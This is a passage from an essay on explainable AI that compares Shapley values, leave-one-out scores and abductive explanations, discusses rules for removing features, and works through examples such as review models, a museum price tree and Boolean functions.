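The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limits on relevance. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. Someone could also rank the importance of the words in x2 alphabetically, with "good" first. That ranking would be the same for any model, which is a good reason to reject it as an explanation of this one. Han and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, two methods for highlighting pixels, for a similar reason. Earlier theory showed that these methods' results do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain.

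Van Fraassen can reply that current science determines which relevance relations are acceptable, and that astral influence is not one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reply as plausible but thin, because it gives no guidance when scientists agree about a theory but disagree over whether it explains something. The dispute about "nice" is of this kind, so van Fraassen's theory can explain why the two sides talk past each other but gives no way to decide between them.

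Once someone fixes the question, though, an answer can be plainly wrong. "Very" alone is not enough for 0.9, because a review with only that word scores 0. Some questions, such as why x1 scored 0.9, have no correct answer because they assume something false. According to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), van Fraassen's questioner assumes that the fact is true, the alternatives are false, and the answer is both true and relevant. Model recovery can also be checked. An explainer that claims to report the coefficients of a linear model is wrong if it returns (8, 3) for the model above.

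The encyclopedia also notes that traditional theories can easily accept that people's interests determine which question they ask. The claim that threatens these theories is that interests still decide whether something is an explanation after the question is complete. The review model doesn't support that claim. Someone who believes in objective explanations can accept everything Camburu and colleagues show and add that the question "Which features mattered?" is incomplete.

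Even a complete question may have several correct answers. The beer review has two minimal sufficient subsets, and x1 has six abductive explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* fixes both the goal of the explanation and the way it simplifies, and searches for conflicts of this sort inside neural networks.

In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues show how to keep accuracy separate from usefulness. They treat an explanation as something a person derives from a theory of the model, which in their case is a system of rules. The rules must match every prediction seen so far, predict new ones well enough, and be open to revision when they fail. Users may choose by preference, such as for shorter rules, only among systems that meet these conditions. This separation follows van Fraassen, who argues in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter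 of *The Scientific Image*, that usefulness is a reason to prefer a theory but not to believe it.

Their program still requires a choice between explainers. Many rule systems could reproduce the same predictions for different reasons, so the program builds its rules only from the features that an existing attribution method marks as important. With a different attribution method, the program may produce different rules that match the observed predictions just as well.

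### Who still defends a single standard

Sarpong and Commey stated the view in its most general form in July 2026, writing that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions. Every method they survey defines importance through choices about the value function, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of alterations, or the rule for passing credit back through a network's layers. They consider it "usually ill-posed" to ask which of two disagreeing methods is correct, because that amounts to asking which axioms someone prefers.

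The word "usually" matters because some disagreements come only from sampling error. The choice is also less arbitrary than "prefers" suggests. For example, a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change has a good reason to avoid weights that do not predict the effects of changes.

Other researchers still work with one standard. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness claim favours Shapley values, while Huang and Marques-Silva judge them inadequate for explanation. In their 2026 framework for evaluating explainers, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the ground truth as a single list (g₁, …, g_D) of each feature's true contribution. They use artificial data so that they can remove features without side effects. This eliminates one source of dispute, but not the one in the review model, where the effect of "nice" depends on which other words are present. Someone still has to decide how to combine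 these effects before the word has one true contribution.

Han and colleagues partly accept this view. They allow as many neighbourhoods as people have uses for, but they propose function approximation as the field's common goal. Once someone has chosen a neighbourhood, they regard the function that fits best there as the best explanation. By that standard, even a reader who only wants to know whether "very good" was enough gets a linear function.

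## What it means to remove a feature

Most of the weights and sets discussed so far depend on what the model returns when some features are missing. The rule for removing features made no difference for the two film reviews, but for a table of loan applications it can change the explanation, even when the model, the input and the explainer stay the same.

Let S be the features we keep and R the features we remove. We write x for the input, b for a baseline and X for a row drawn at random from the data. Four removal rules are common:

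| Rule | Value function | What replaces the removed features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | v(S) = m(x_S, b_R) | The baseline's values |
| Marginal | v(S) = E[ m(x_S, X_R) ] | Values from any row of the data |
| Conditional | v(S) = E[ m(x_S, X_R) given X_S = x_S ] | Values from rows that match the kept features |
| Deletion | v(S) = m(x_S) | Nothing, so the input is shorter |

Suppose we remove income from the application of an unemployed 22-year-old. Under the marginal rule, we replace it with the incomes of all applicants, including surgeons, while under the conditional rule we use only those of other unemployed 22-year-olds. With a fixed baseline, we use a single number, such as zero or the average income. Many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional rule "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region of realistic inputs.

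Even these definitions leave some choices open. Under the marginal rule, for example, the replacements for two removed features can come from the same row or from different rows. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that returns x₁x₂, with data in which both features are 0 in half the rows and both are 1 in the other half. The average output is 0.5 if the replacements come from the same row and 0.25 if they come from different rows. The Shapley values for the input (1, 1) therefore add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

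### A feature and its copy

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through an even simpler case. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a fair coin. For the input (1, 1), the two rules differ in only one entry of the value function:

| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional |
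|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

If we keep only x₂ = 1, the marginal rule still draws x₁ from all the data, so the average output is 0.5. Under the conditional rule, x₁ must be 1 as well, because the two features are always equal, and the output is 1. This one entry changes every kind of explanation:

| Explanation | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
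| Shapley values of (x₁, x₂) | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Leave-one-out scores | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Minimal sufficient subsets | {x₁} | {x₁} and {x₂} |

Using a fixed baseline changes the Shapley values again. They are (1, 0) with the baseline (0, 0), and both are zero with the baseline (1, 1), because the input then equals the baseline. The abductive explanations also change if we treat inputs with unequal features as impossible, because fixing x₂ at 1 then guarantees the output.

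Under the conditional rule, x₂ gets credit even though the model doesn't use it. This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, because the null player axiom applies to the value function, not the model. x₂ is not a null player in the conditional value function, since adding it to the empty set raises the function's value from 0.5 to 1.

### The case for ignoring the dependence

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they used marginal averages as an approximation, assuming that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the right definition, and that computing the conditional averages more accurately makes SHAP worse.

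Janzing and colleagues start from the difference between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that x₁ is 1, we learn that x₂ is also 1, but setting x₁ to 1 leaves x₂ unchanged. To find out how an input affects the output, we have to set that input and draw the others from their usual distribution, whatever value we chose. This gives the marginal rule. Janzing and colleagues argue that we don't need to know how age, income and debt affect each other in the world, because the question concerns only the numbers entered into the program, and those numbers cause its output.

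Sundararajan and Najmi found the same fault in a real model. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional rule also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that such a result could lead someone checking a model for fairness to think it uses a protected characteristic when it does not.

They also show that the conditional rule is unstable when we apply it directly to a dataset. Suppose no other row shares any feature value with the explained row. Keeping any one feature then leaves only that row, so the first feature in each order gets all the credit. Averaged over the orders, all features get equal shares, whatever the model does. A tiny amount of random noise in the diabetes data can cause this. Averaging over similar rows helps, but the weights then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

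Their objection that conditional values violate additivity is weaker, because their worked example counts one feature in each of two models but both features in the sum of the models. If we count both features throughout, the credits do add up.

Sundararajan and Najmi favour a fixed baseline. They prove a uniqueness theorem for it, using axioms about the model itself. The user still has to choose the baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi see as useful flexibility. For example, to explain a loan rejection using only features the applicant can change, the user can choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no credit.

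### The case against impossible inputs

The marginal rule can produce an input that combines a child's height with an adult's weight. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that a model's output for such an input may be meaningless, because the model was not trained on inputs like it. They show a handwritten digit spliced with pixels from other digits, and the results don't look like any digit.

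Suppose the model in the copy example returned 6x₁ − 5x₂ instead. Its predictions would be the same on every input that can occur, because x₁ and x₂ are equal on those inputs. Its marginal Shapley values would change from 0.5 and 0 to 3 and −2.5, while its conditional values would stay at 0.25 each. A defender of the marginal rule can point out that the two models are different functions, though they differ only on inputs that never occur.

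Frye and colleagues tested the objection on artificial data with 20 features per row. In 99 per cent of the rows, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden bit, 0 or 1. The other rows were outliers, in which the first five features were readings of the opposite bit. They trained a model that recognised the outliers without error, and counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features had the five largest Shapley values. With the marginal rule, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The conditional rule made far fewer errors.

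This standard of correctness is based on patterns in the data, so it suits the conditional rule. But Frye and colleagues also found the cause of the errors. Even when the calculation left out the five odd features, splicing rows together broke the pattern among the others, so the model detected outliers that the explainer had created.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether people earn more than 50,000 dollars, then adjusted it to depend less on the column for sex. The two versions gave the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data, but the average marginal Shapley value of sex fell to zero in the second. They conclude that the marginal rule can hide a bias, since other columns still contain the information. This is the reverse of Sundararajan and Najmi's warning. Both concerns are reasonable, because an auditor may want to know whether the program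 uses the column or whether its decisions vary with sex.

### Whether the purpose decides

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) proposes that neither rule is right in general. The marginal rule is "true to the model" because it credits only features that the model uses. The conditional rule is "true to the data" because it shares credit among features that carry the same information. This proposal also answers Kumar and colleagues, who see the existence of two rules as a reason to doubt Shapley-based explanations altogether.

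A linear model shows how correlated features can share credit. Suppose the model returns x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature follows a normal distribution with average 0 and variance 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). The marginal Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional values are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. The marginal and conditional values are the same when ρ is 0. As ρ approaches 1, the conditional values for x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5.

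Chen and colleagues support each side with an experiment. For the model's side, they trained a model on loan data to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced the highest-ranked ones with average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This is unsurprising because they measured risk in log odds, and in this kind of model a feature's marginal weight is exactly the change in log odds that the replacement causes. The test also changes only the numbers on the form, whereas actually earning more may change an applicant's other features too.

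To test explanations meant to describe the data, one experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model trained on this data was a sparse linear one, which tends to pick one gene from a group of similar ones and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. But another linear model, which spreads its coefficients over similar genes, did about as well with the marginal rule. Fitting that model took seconds, while the preparation for the conditional values took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the world can therefore change the model instead of the removal rule.

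I would not say that the proposal ended the dispute, and neither did the people in it.

 

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023), written in part by two of Janzing's co-authors, later sought a compromise. It accepts that the marginal rule makes explanations depend on irrelevant inputs, and objects that the conditional rule depends too heavily on the data. Its own rule sets features as the marginal rule does, but runs the model only on realistic inputs. *RelShap* (2026), which proposes another rule, notes that a program usually decides which inputs are realistic, and that the explanations may depend on how good the program is.

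### Artefacts in two beer reviews

Removal can also distort an explanation when there is no disagreement over a dataset. The beer-review models of Camburu and colleagues link each sentiment word to the nearest aspect of the beer. If all the words have the same sign, the strongest one counts. A blank has no sentiment, but it still takes up a position when the model measures distances.

One of the models returns the score for smell. For "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell." it returns −0.3, the value of "peculiar". "Horrible" has a value of −1, but it counts towards taste. The score changes as follows when we cover words:

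| Review | Smell score |
|---|---|
| Tastes horrible, peculiar smell. | −0.3 |
| ___ horrible, peculiar smell. | −1 |
| ___ horrible, ___ smell. | −1 |
| Tastes horrible, ___ smell. | 0 |

Without "Tastes", "horrible" can only refer to the smell, so the score falls to −1. "Tastes" therefore gets credit for keeping the score up. Its Shapley value is 0.26, twice the size of the −0.13 for "peculiar", the word that describes the smell. "Horrible" gets −0.14. The leave-one-out score of "Tastes" is even larger, at 0.7.

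These weights are defensible, since the model does use "Tastes" to determine which aspect "horrible" describes. But the size of the effect comes from replacing "Tastes" with a blank. If we replace it with "Appearance", "horrible" counts towards appearance and the smell score stays at −0.3. The minimal sufficient subset, {peculiar, smell}, avoids this problem here.

In the second review, one of the minimal sufficient subsets is misleading. The taste model returns 1 for "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." because of the first "amazing". (The published figure prints 0.6, which does not follow from the rules.) "Tastes" and the first "amazing" form a minimal sufficient subset. So do "Tastes" and the second "amazing", because the model counts the second "amazing" towards taste once "smell" is covered. This subset meets the definition, even though the second "amazing" describes the smell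 in the full review. The Shapley values separate the two words better, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

### Measurements from 2026

Similar artefacts occur in real models. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that read tables as text, gives the example of deleting the "5" from "Age: 50". The model then receives "Age: 0", a false value rather than a missing one. TabSHAP deletes the whole entry instead.

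*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) measured how masking letters with the placeholder N changes the input to DNABERT-2, a model that groups DNA letters into longer units called tokens. Masking breaks up these groups. Sequences of 512 letters averaged 111.5 tokens before masking and 445.9 after 300 letters were masked. A change in the output may therefore come from the lost letters or from the new grouping, so the results are not directly comparable with those from a model that groups letters differently.

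*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a language model trained to fill in masked words, so a mask is a familiar input that marks missing information. Models trained only to predict the next word have no such input. This gives good reason to expect fewer artefacts from masking, but it would not prevent the ones in the beer reviews, where the model already treats a blank as neutral.

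In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) tested models that detect floods in radar images. They replaced patches of the image in five ways, including setting the pixels to the lowest value, copying in a patch from elsewhere and shuffling the patch's own pixels. They also varied the size and shape of the patches. The resulting maps of important regions were ambiguous and sometimes contradicted each other.

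In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) isolated the removal rule more strictly by comparing eight versions of the Shapley value on five datasets about financial and medical risk. They estimated all eight in the same way so that software differences could not explain the results. The versions fell into families that ranked features similarly, and no version was best on every measure. A baseline of zeros did best in the test that removed features in order of importance, but its rankings did not match those of the rules that draw replacements from data.

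### What remains under a single rule

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, separate the two sources of disagreement mathematically. Their first result concerns explanations that use different removal rules but combine the outputs in the same way. The difference between the marginal and the conditional weights is then itself an explanation, of the function

δ(S) = E[ (r − 1) × m(x_S, X_R) ],

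where the average is marginal and r is how much more likely the replacement values are once we know the kept features. If the features are independent, r is always 1 and the difference disappears. In the copy example, δ is 0.5 when we keep only x₂ and 0 otherwise. Its Shapley values are −0.25 and 0.25, exactly the change from (0.5, 0) to (0.25, 0.25).

Their second result is that methods that share a removal rule but combine the outputs differently, such as Shapley values and leave-one-out scores, can give different weights only if features interact. Features interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Under the marginal rule, the copy example has no interactions, so both methods give x₁ a weight of 0.5 and x₂ a weight of 0.

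However, the two sources are not fully independent. Under the conditional rule, each feature alone raises the output by 0.5, but both together also raise it by only 0.5. The value function therefore contains an interaction of −0.5, even though the model simply returns x₁. This interaction comes from the dependence between the features in the data, and it makes the Shapley values and leave-one-out scores disagree under the conditional rule.

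Herbinger and colleagues also reduce disagreement in practice by dividing the data into regions and explaining each region separately. With hourly bicycle rental data and at most eight regions, the difference between marginal and conditional effects of single features fell to between 11 and 16 per cent of its original size, and the corresponding difference in overall feature importance fell to between 2 and 5 per cent. However, each explanation now answers a narrower question, because it compares an hour only with other hours in its region.

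The different weights for "nice" in the second film review come entirely from the effects that "nice" shares with "good" and "very", not from the removal rule. Someone who has chosen a removal rule must still decide how much of those shared effects to credit to "nice".

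## Whether a feature the prediction does not need deserves credit

"Nice" gets a Shapley value of 0.367 for x2, although "very good" determines the score without it. Some researchers working on abductive explanations, the minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction, think such a word should get a value of zero. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have argued this in a series of papers since 2023.

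They call a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* if it belongs to none. Because abductive and contrastive explanations are dual, the relevant features are also exactly those that appear in contrastive explanations. An irrelevant feature is therefore never part of a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, or of a minimal change that would alter it. In x2, only "very" and "good" are relevant to the score of exactly 0.9.

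Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give three reasons for leaving irrelevant features out of an explanation. First, once we fix the features in any abductive explanation, an irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the prediction. Second, Occam's razor favours the simplest explanation. Third, if redundant features were acceptable, we could always list every feature, which would explain nothing. The last two reasons show that irrelevant features do not belong in a minimal set of features, but someone who asks for feature weights may not be looking for such a set.

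### A tree whose deciding feature gets zero

Marques-Silva presents a decision tree with three features, where x1 and x2 are 0 or 1 and x3 is 0, 1 or 2:

- If x1 = 1, the output is 1.
- If x1 = 0 and x3 = 1, the output is 4 when x2 = 0 and 7 when x2 = 1.
- Otherwise, the output is 0.

We can read it as a museum's price list. People with an annual pass (x1 = 1) pay a 1 euro booking fee whatever they choose. Without a pass, a concert (x3 = 1) costs 4 euros for children and 7 for adults (x2 = 1), while the collection (x3 = 0) and the garden (x3 = 2) are free. The input (1, 1, 2) is an adult with a pass who visits the garden and pays 1 euro.

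The pass alone guarantees that price, so {x1} is the only abductive explanation. It is also the only contrastive one, because nothing else about the visit could change the price as long as she has the pass. For the Shapley values, we treat all twelve possible inputs as equally likely and average the output over those that agree with the fixed features:

| Features fixed at (1, 1, 2) | Expected output |
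|---|---|
| none | 17/12 ≈ 1.417 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 5/3 ≈ 1.667 |
| x3 | 0.5 |
| x1, x2 | 1 |
| x1, x3 | 1 |
| x2, x3 | 0.5 |
| all three | 1 |

Feature x1 changes the expected output by −0.417 when it comes first, by −0.667 after x2 alone, and by +0.5 after x3 alone or after both. These four cases make up 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 of the orders, so the weighted sum, and x1's credit, is exactly 0. Feature x2 changes the expected output only when it comes first, so its credit is 0.25/3 ≈ 0.083. Feature x3 changes it by −0.917 when it comes first and by −1.167 after x2 alone, but has no effect once x1 is fixed, so its credit is −0.5.

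The Shapley values are thus (0, 0.083, −0.5), which give the only relevant feature zero credit and both irrelevant features nonzero credit. The features here are independent, so the marginal and conditional removal rules agree, and the choice between them cannot explain this result as it did for correlated features.

A fixed baseline doesn't prevent irrelevant features from getting credit either. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) use a model that returns 1 if x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise. With the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0. All the credit goes to x₂, which is irrelevant because x₁ = 1 already fixes the output.

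The misplaced credit can also be as large as we like. In another of Marques-Silva's examples, the output is again 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it is 1 − 6α if x2 = 0 and 1 + 2α if x2 = 1. The Shapley values at (1, 1) are 0 for x1 and α for x2, and we can choose α freely. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) say the fault arises because the model's behaviour on inputs that have nothing to do with the prediction can change the Shapley values arbitrarily.

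### What the values do measure

Nobody, including the developers of SHAP, seems to have published a reply to these examples. But the earlier defence of Shapley values, that they correctly divide the difference between the prediction and the average output, applies here too. That difference is 1 − 1.417 = −0.417, so the museum visitor paid about 42 cents less than the average, mainly because she did not go to a concert. Her pass gets a value of zero because a pass saves money at concerts and costs a euro everywhere else, and the two effects cancel out.

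Marques-Silva also shows a second tree, with 2 and 3 in place of 4 and 7. Nothing changes for anyone with a pass, but the Shapley values become (0.278, 0.028, −0.222). Critics see this as the clearest example of the absurdity. A defender would reply that the values should change, because they compare the visitor's price with the average. Cheaper concerts lower the average price from 1.42 to 0.92 euros, so the visitor now pays more than average instead of less.

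I find the defence sound as far as it goes, but it comes at a price.

A value of zero does not show that a feature had no influence. In a 2010 paper that introduced many researchers to Shapley-based explanations, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko claimed that the values would reflect any effect a feature might have on the output. Marques-Silva and Huang quote this claim, and the tree is a counterexample to it. Someone who saw the values (0, 0.083, −0.5) and ignored the pass because its value was zero would overlook the only feature that could have changed this visitor's price.

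The word "irrelevant" can mislead people too. Marques-Silva and Huang's own example works like an alarm with a mute switch. It has four features, each 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if x1 = 0 (not muted) and exactly one of the three sensors x2, x3 and x4 is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the alarm is silent. The only abductive explanation is {x2, x3, x4}, because with no sensor triggered the alarm stays silent whether or not it is muted, which makes x1 irrelevant. Yet x1 has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, 0.172, while each sensor gets −0.120.

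They consider the objection that the signs account for this, since x1 pushes the output up and the sensors push it down. They answer that x1 plays no role in keeping the output at 0 or in changing it. Although x1 is irrelevant to why the alarm is silent, it does determine whether a sensor can change the output. Triggering one sensor sets off the alarm only because the alarm is not muted. The contrastive explanation {x2} assumes this condition, because it holds x1 at its actual value.

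### Every Boolean function of four features

To find out how common such conflicts are, Marques-Silva and Huang went through all 65,536 functions that take four features of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. They left out the two constant functions and checked the other 65,534 at each of their 16 inputs, comparing values by absolute size:

| Conflict at one or more inputs | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero value | 99.67% |
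| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature gets zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.90% |

The first figure mostly reflects the difference between the two definitions. Take the function "x1 or x2" at the input (1, 0). Here x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x2 is irrelevant. But if x1 is unknown, learning that x2 = 0 lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5, so x2 gets a credit of −0.125. An irrelevant feature gets zero credit only if it never changes the expected output or its effects cancel out, which is rare.

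The second figure is more damaging, because a wrong order could lead someone to focus on the wrong feature. However, a function is counted even if the conflict occurs at only one of its 16 inputs. Marques-Silva and Huang found 105,184 such conflicts among 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, so at most about 10 per cent of the combinations can have a conflict. For the last row of the table, the limit is below 0.2 per cent.

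Neither way of counting shows how often these conflicts occur in trained models. The enumeration treats all functions and all inputs as equally likely, including many functions that no training data would produce. Real models also have more features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* claims a proof that such conflicts exist for any number of features above two or three. The proof would show that conflicts are not limited to tiny functions, but not how often they arise in practice.

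Another possible objection is that the examples average class labels such as 4 and 7 as if they were quantities like prices. Marques-Silva and colleagues respond with a model whose inputs and output take values in continuous ranges. If x1 is at least 0.5, the model returns x1. Otherwise, it returns x2 − 2 when x2 is below 0.5 and x2 + 1 when it is not. At (1, 1), the Shapley values are 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, even though x1 alone determines the output.

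### A repair that keeps Shapley's formula

The critics have since concluded that Shapley's formula is not at fault. Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function, which averages the model's output, and propose two replacements. The first measures how likely the prediction is to stay the same:

v(S) = P( m(z) = m(x) ), where z is a random input that agrees with x on S.

For regression models, two outputs count as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount δ. In the museum tree, half of all inputs give an output of 1. Fixing x1 raises this share to 100 per cent, and fixing x2 or x3 never changes it, so the new values are (0.5, 0, 0). The second tree has the same values, because they no longer depend on whether the other prices are 4 and 7 or 2 and 3. The method also works when the classes are not numbers.

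Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees from the critics' earlier work, with 112 inputs in total. The ordinary SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the inputs, and a version with the new value function never did. But the first repair is incomplete. For "x1 or x2" at (1, 0), the chance of getting the same prediction equals the expected output, so x2 still gets −0.125.

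The second replacement asks for a guarantee:

v(S) = 1 if fixing S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

The values are now (1, 0, 0) for the museum tree and (1, 0) for "x1 or x2". Under this rule, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Suppose that adding feature i turns a set that does not guarantee the prediction into one that does. The larger set contains an abductive explanation, which must include i because otherwise the smaller set would already guarantee the prediction. So only relevant features can get credit. Conversely, if i belongs to an abductive explanation, the rest of that explanation does not guarantee the prediction, so i gets some credit for being added to it.

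The idea comes from the study of voting. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power by how often that voter's arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Here, the voters are features, and a coalition wins if its features guarantee the prediction.

Létoffé and colleagues also prove that we get the same values if we start from contrastive explanations and assign 1 to a set of features when changing them can change the prediction. The earlier four-feature tree has the abductive explanations {1, 4} and {3, 4} and the contrastive explanations {4} and {1, 3}. Feature 4 completes a set that guarantees the prediction in two thirds of the orders, and features 1 and 3 do so in one sixth each. The fractions are the same if we count the orders in which each feature completes a set that can change the prediction. We can therefore use the same weights whether we take an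 explanation to show what is sufficient for the prediction or what would change it.

### Tests on trained classifiers

Exact corrected values are hard to compute, even for some kinds of model whose ordinary Shapley values are easy. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore built nuSHAP, a prototype that approximates the corrected values. It samples the orders in which features are added, using enough samples to keep the error below 0.0015 with a probability of at least 98.5 per cent. To check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction, it tests a sample of inputs instead of every possible input.

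One study compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and a collection of handwritten digits, using models that ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. It explained 50 predictions for each table and 20 for the digits, using the same sampled inputs for both programs. The rankings were compared with an overlap score based on the top five features, with the most weight on the first places. With SHAP's values ranked by absolute size, the average overlap was 0.84 for the iris dataset, which has four features, 0.31 for a dataset about income, 0.08 for one with 85 features, and 0 for the digits.

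Marques-Silva and colleagues conclude that SHAP's rankings are misleading in almost all the tests. The results support only the weaker conclusion that the two programs often rank features differently. The programs were built to measure different things, so we can't tell from their disagreement which one is wrong unless we already accept relevance as the standard.

The overlap score also makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is. With the settings Marques-Silva and colleagues use, a sum that stops at the fifth place gives identical lists a score of only 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97, or 0.94 when there are just four features. They are surprised that the score never reaches 1, but the highest scores they report are 0.97 overall and 0.94 for iris, so some of the rankings probably matched completely. Two lists with the same five features in reverse order would score only 0.12. Ties are another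 problem, because the order of the features that nuSHAP scores at zero is arbitrary.

nuSHAP's guarantee is weaker than the one for the exact values because nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, so a feature that is relevant to the model can still get a value of zero. Marques-Silva's talk cites a further paper from 2023 as evidence that ordinary Shapley values conflict with relevance in practical classifiers too.

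### Whether the repair settles the dispute

The corrected values are still Shapley values and satisfy Shapley's axioms, so the disagreement is not over those axioms or between weights and sets. The repair changes the quantity being divided, from the visitor's saving of 42 cents to a guarantee whose value is 1 for every prediction. The corrected values therefore cannot show how much the garden saved her compared with the average visit, or whether a feature raised or lowered the price.

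The corrected values also give credit to features that the model did not use. For the employed applicant who would have passed either check of the earlier lending rule, the corrected values are two thirds for income and one sixth each for the job and the savings, even though the rule did not check the savings. Like the original values, the corrected ones depend on situations other than the actual one.

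For numerical predictions, a feature's relevance still depends on the δ we choose. If only a score of exactly 0.9 counts as the same prediction for x2, the corrected values are 0 for "nice" and 0.5 each for "good" and "very". If we set δ to 0.2, a score of 0.7 also counts, so "nice" alone guarantees the prediction. It then gets two thirds of the credit, and "good" and "very" get one sixth each.

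## Why one list of feature weights leaves information out

The corrected Shapley values divide a different quantity among the features, but they still assign each feature a single number. Two models that work in opposite ways can get the same list of numbers, even when every number is exactly correct under the definition used.

Suppose two features both equal 1, and each has a baseline of 0. The model AND returns 1 only if both features are 1, and the model OR returns 1 if at least one feature is 1.

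| Features present | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

When the features are added one at a time, the second one adds 1 to the output of AND, and the first one adds 1 to the output of OR. Each feature is first in one order and second in the other, so averaging over both orders gives Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5) for both models. Someone who sees only these values can't tell whether the prediction needs both features or whether either one is enough.

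AND and OR are two members of a larger family. Every model of the form

t(x₁ + x₂) + (1 − 2t)x₁x₂

has the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5) at this input, whatever t is. AND has t = 0, OR has t = 1, and the plain average of the two features has t = 0.5. If we remove one feature, the output is t, so the list is compatible with any result of that removal.

### Counting what a list can hold

A value function on n features assigns a number to each of the 2ⁿ subsets of those features. If we set the empty set's value to 0, the other 2ⁿ − 1 values can still vary freely, but an attribution has only n weights. With ten features, an attribution reduces 1,023 values to 10 weights.

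Shapley values and leave-one-out scores are weighted sums of these outputs. With ten features, any such method gives every feature zero weight for a family of value functions with at least 1,013 dimensions. Adding any member of that family to a value function leaves its feature weights unchanged. For Shapley values with two features, one member returns 1 for each feature alone and 0 otherwise. This is the difference between OR and AND, so both have the same Shapley values.

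Choosing different weights therefore only changes which models look the same. Leave-one-out scores distinguish AND, which gets (1, 1), from OR, which gets (0, 0). But if a model has three features and returns 1 whenever at least two are present, all three leave-one-out scores are 0, and they would be 0 whatever the model returned for a single feature. Using a set of features instead of weights has the same problem, because ten features have only 1,024 subsets, too few to give every possible model a different one.

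The argument covers all possible value functions, but many models have simpler ones. If each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, n numbers describe the value function completely. The only information lost is about interactions between features, so the amount lost depends on the prediction. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) treat the Shapley values as a projection of the value function onto a smaller space, and calculate a residual for the part that the projection discards. They suggest using the residual to warn people who might overestimate how much they can learn about a model from its Shapley values.

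### Three ways to share an interaction

We have already split the value function of x2 into separate pieces for "nice" (0.7) and "good" (0.6), and shared pieces for "nice" and "good" (−0.6), "good" and "very" (0.3), and all three words (−0.1). Anyone who wants one number per word has to decide what to do with the shared pieces. We can ignore them, divide each one equally among its members, or give every member the whole piece:

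| Shared pieces | "nice" | "good" | "very" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count none | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Share equally | 0.367 | 0.417 | 0.117 | 0.9 |
| Give each member the whole | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The top row contains the scores of the words alone, the middle row the Shapley values, and the bottom row the leave-one-out scores. "Nice" ranks first, second and last in these rows, although the model, the review and the removal rule stay the same. Only the Shapley values, which share each piece equally, add up to 0.9. The leave-one-out scores don't, because they include each pair's piece twice and the triple's piece three times.

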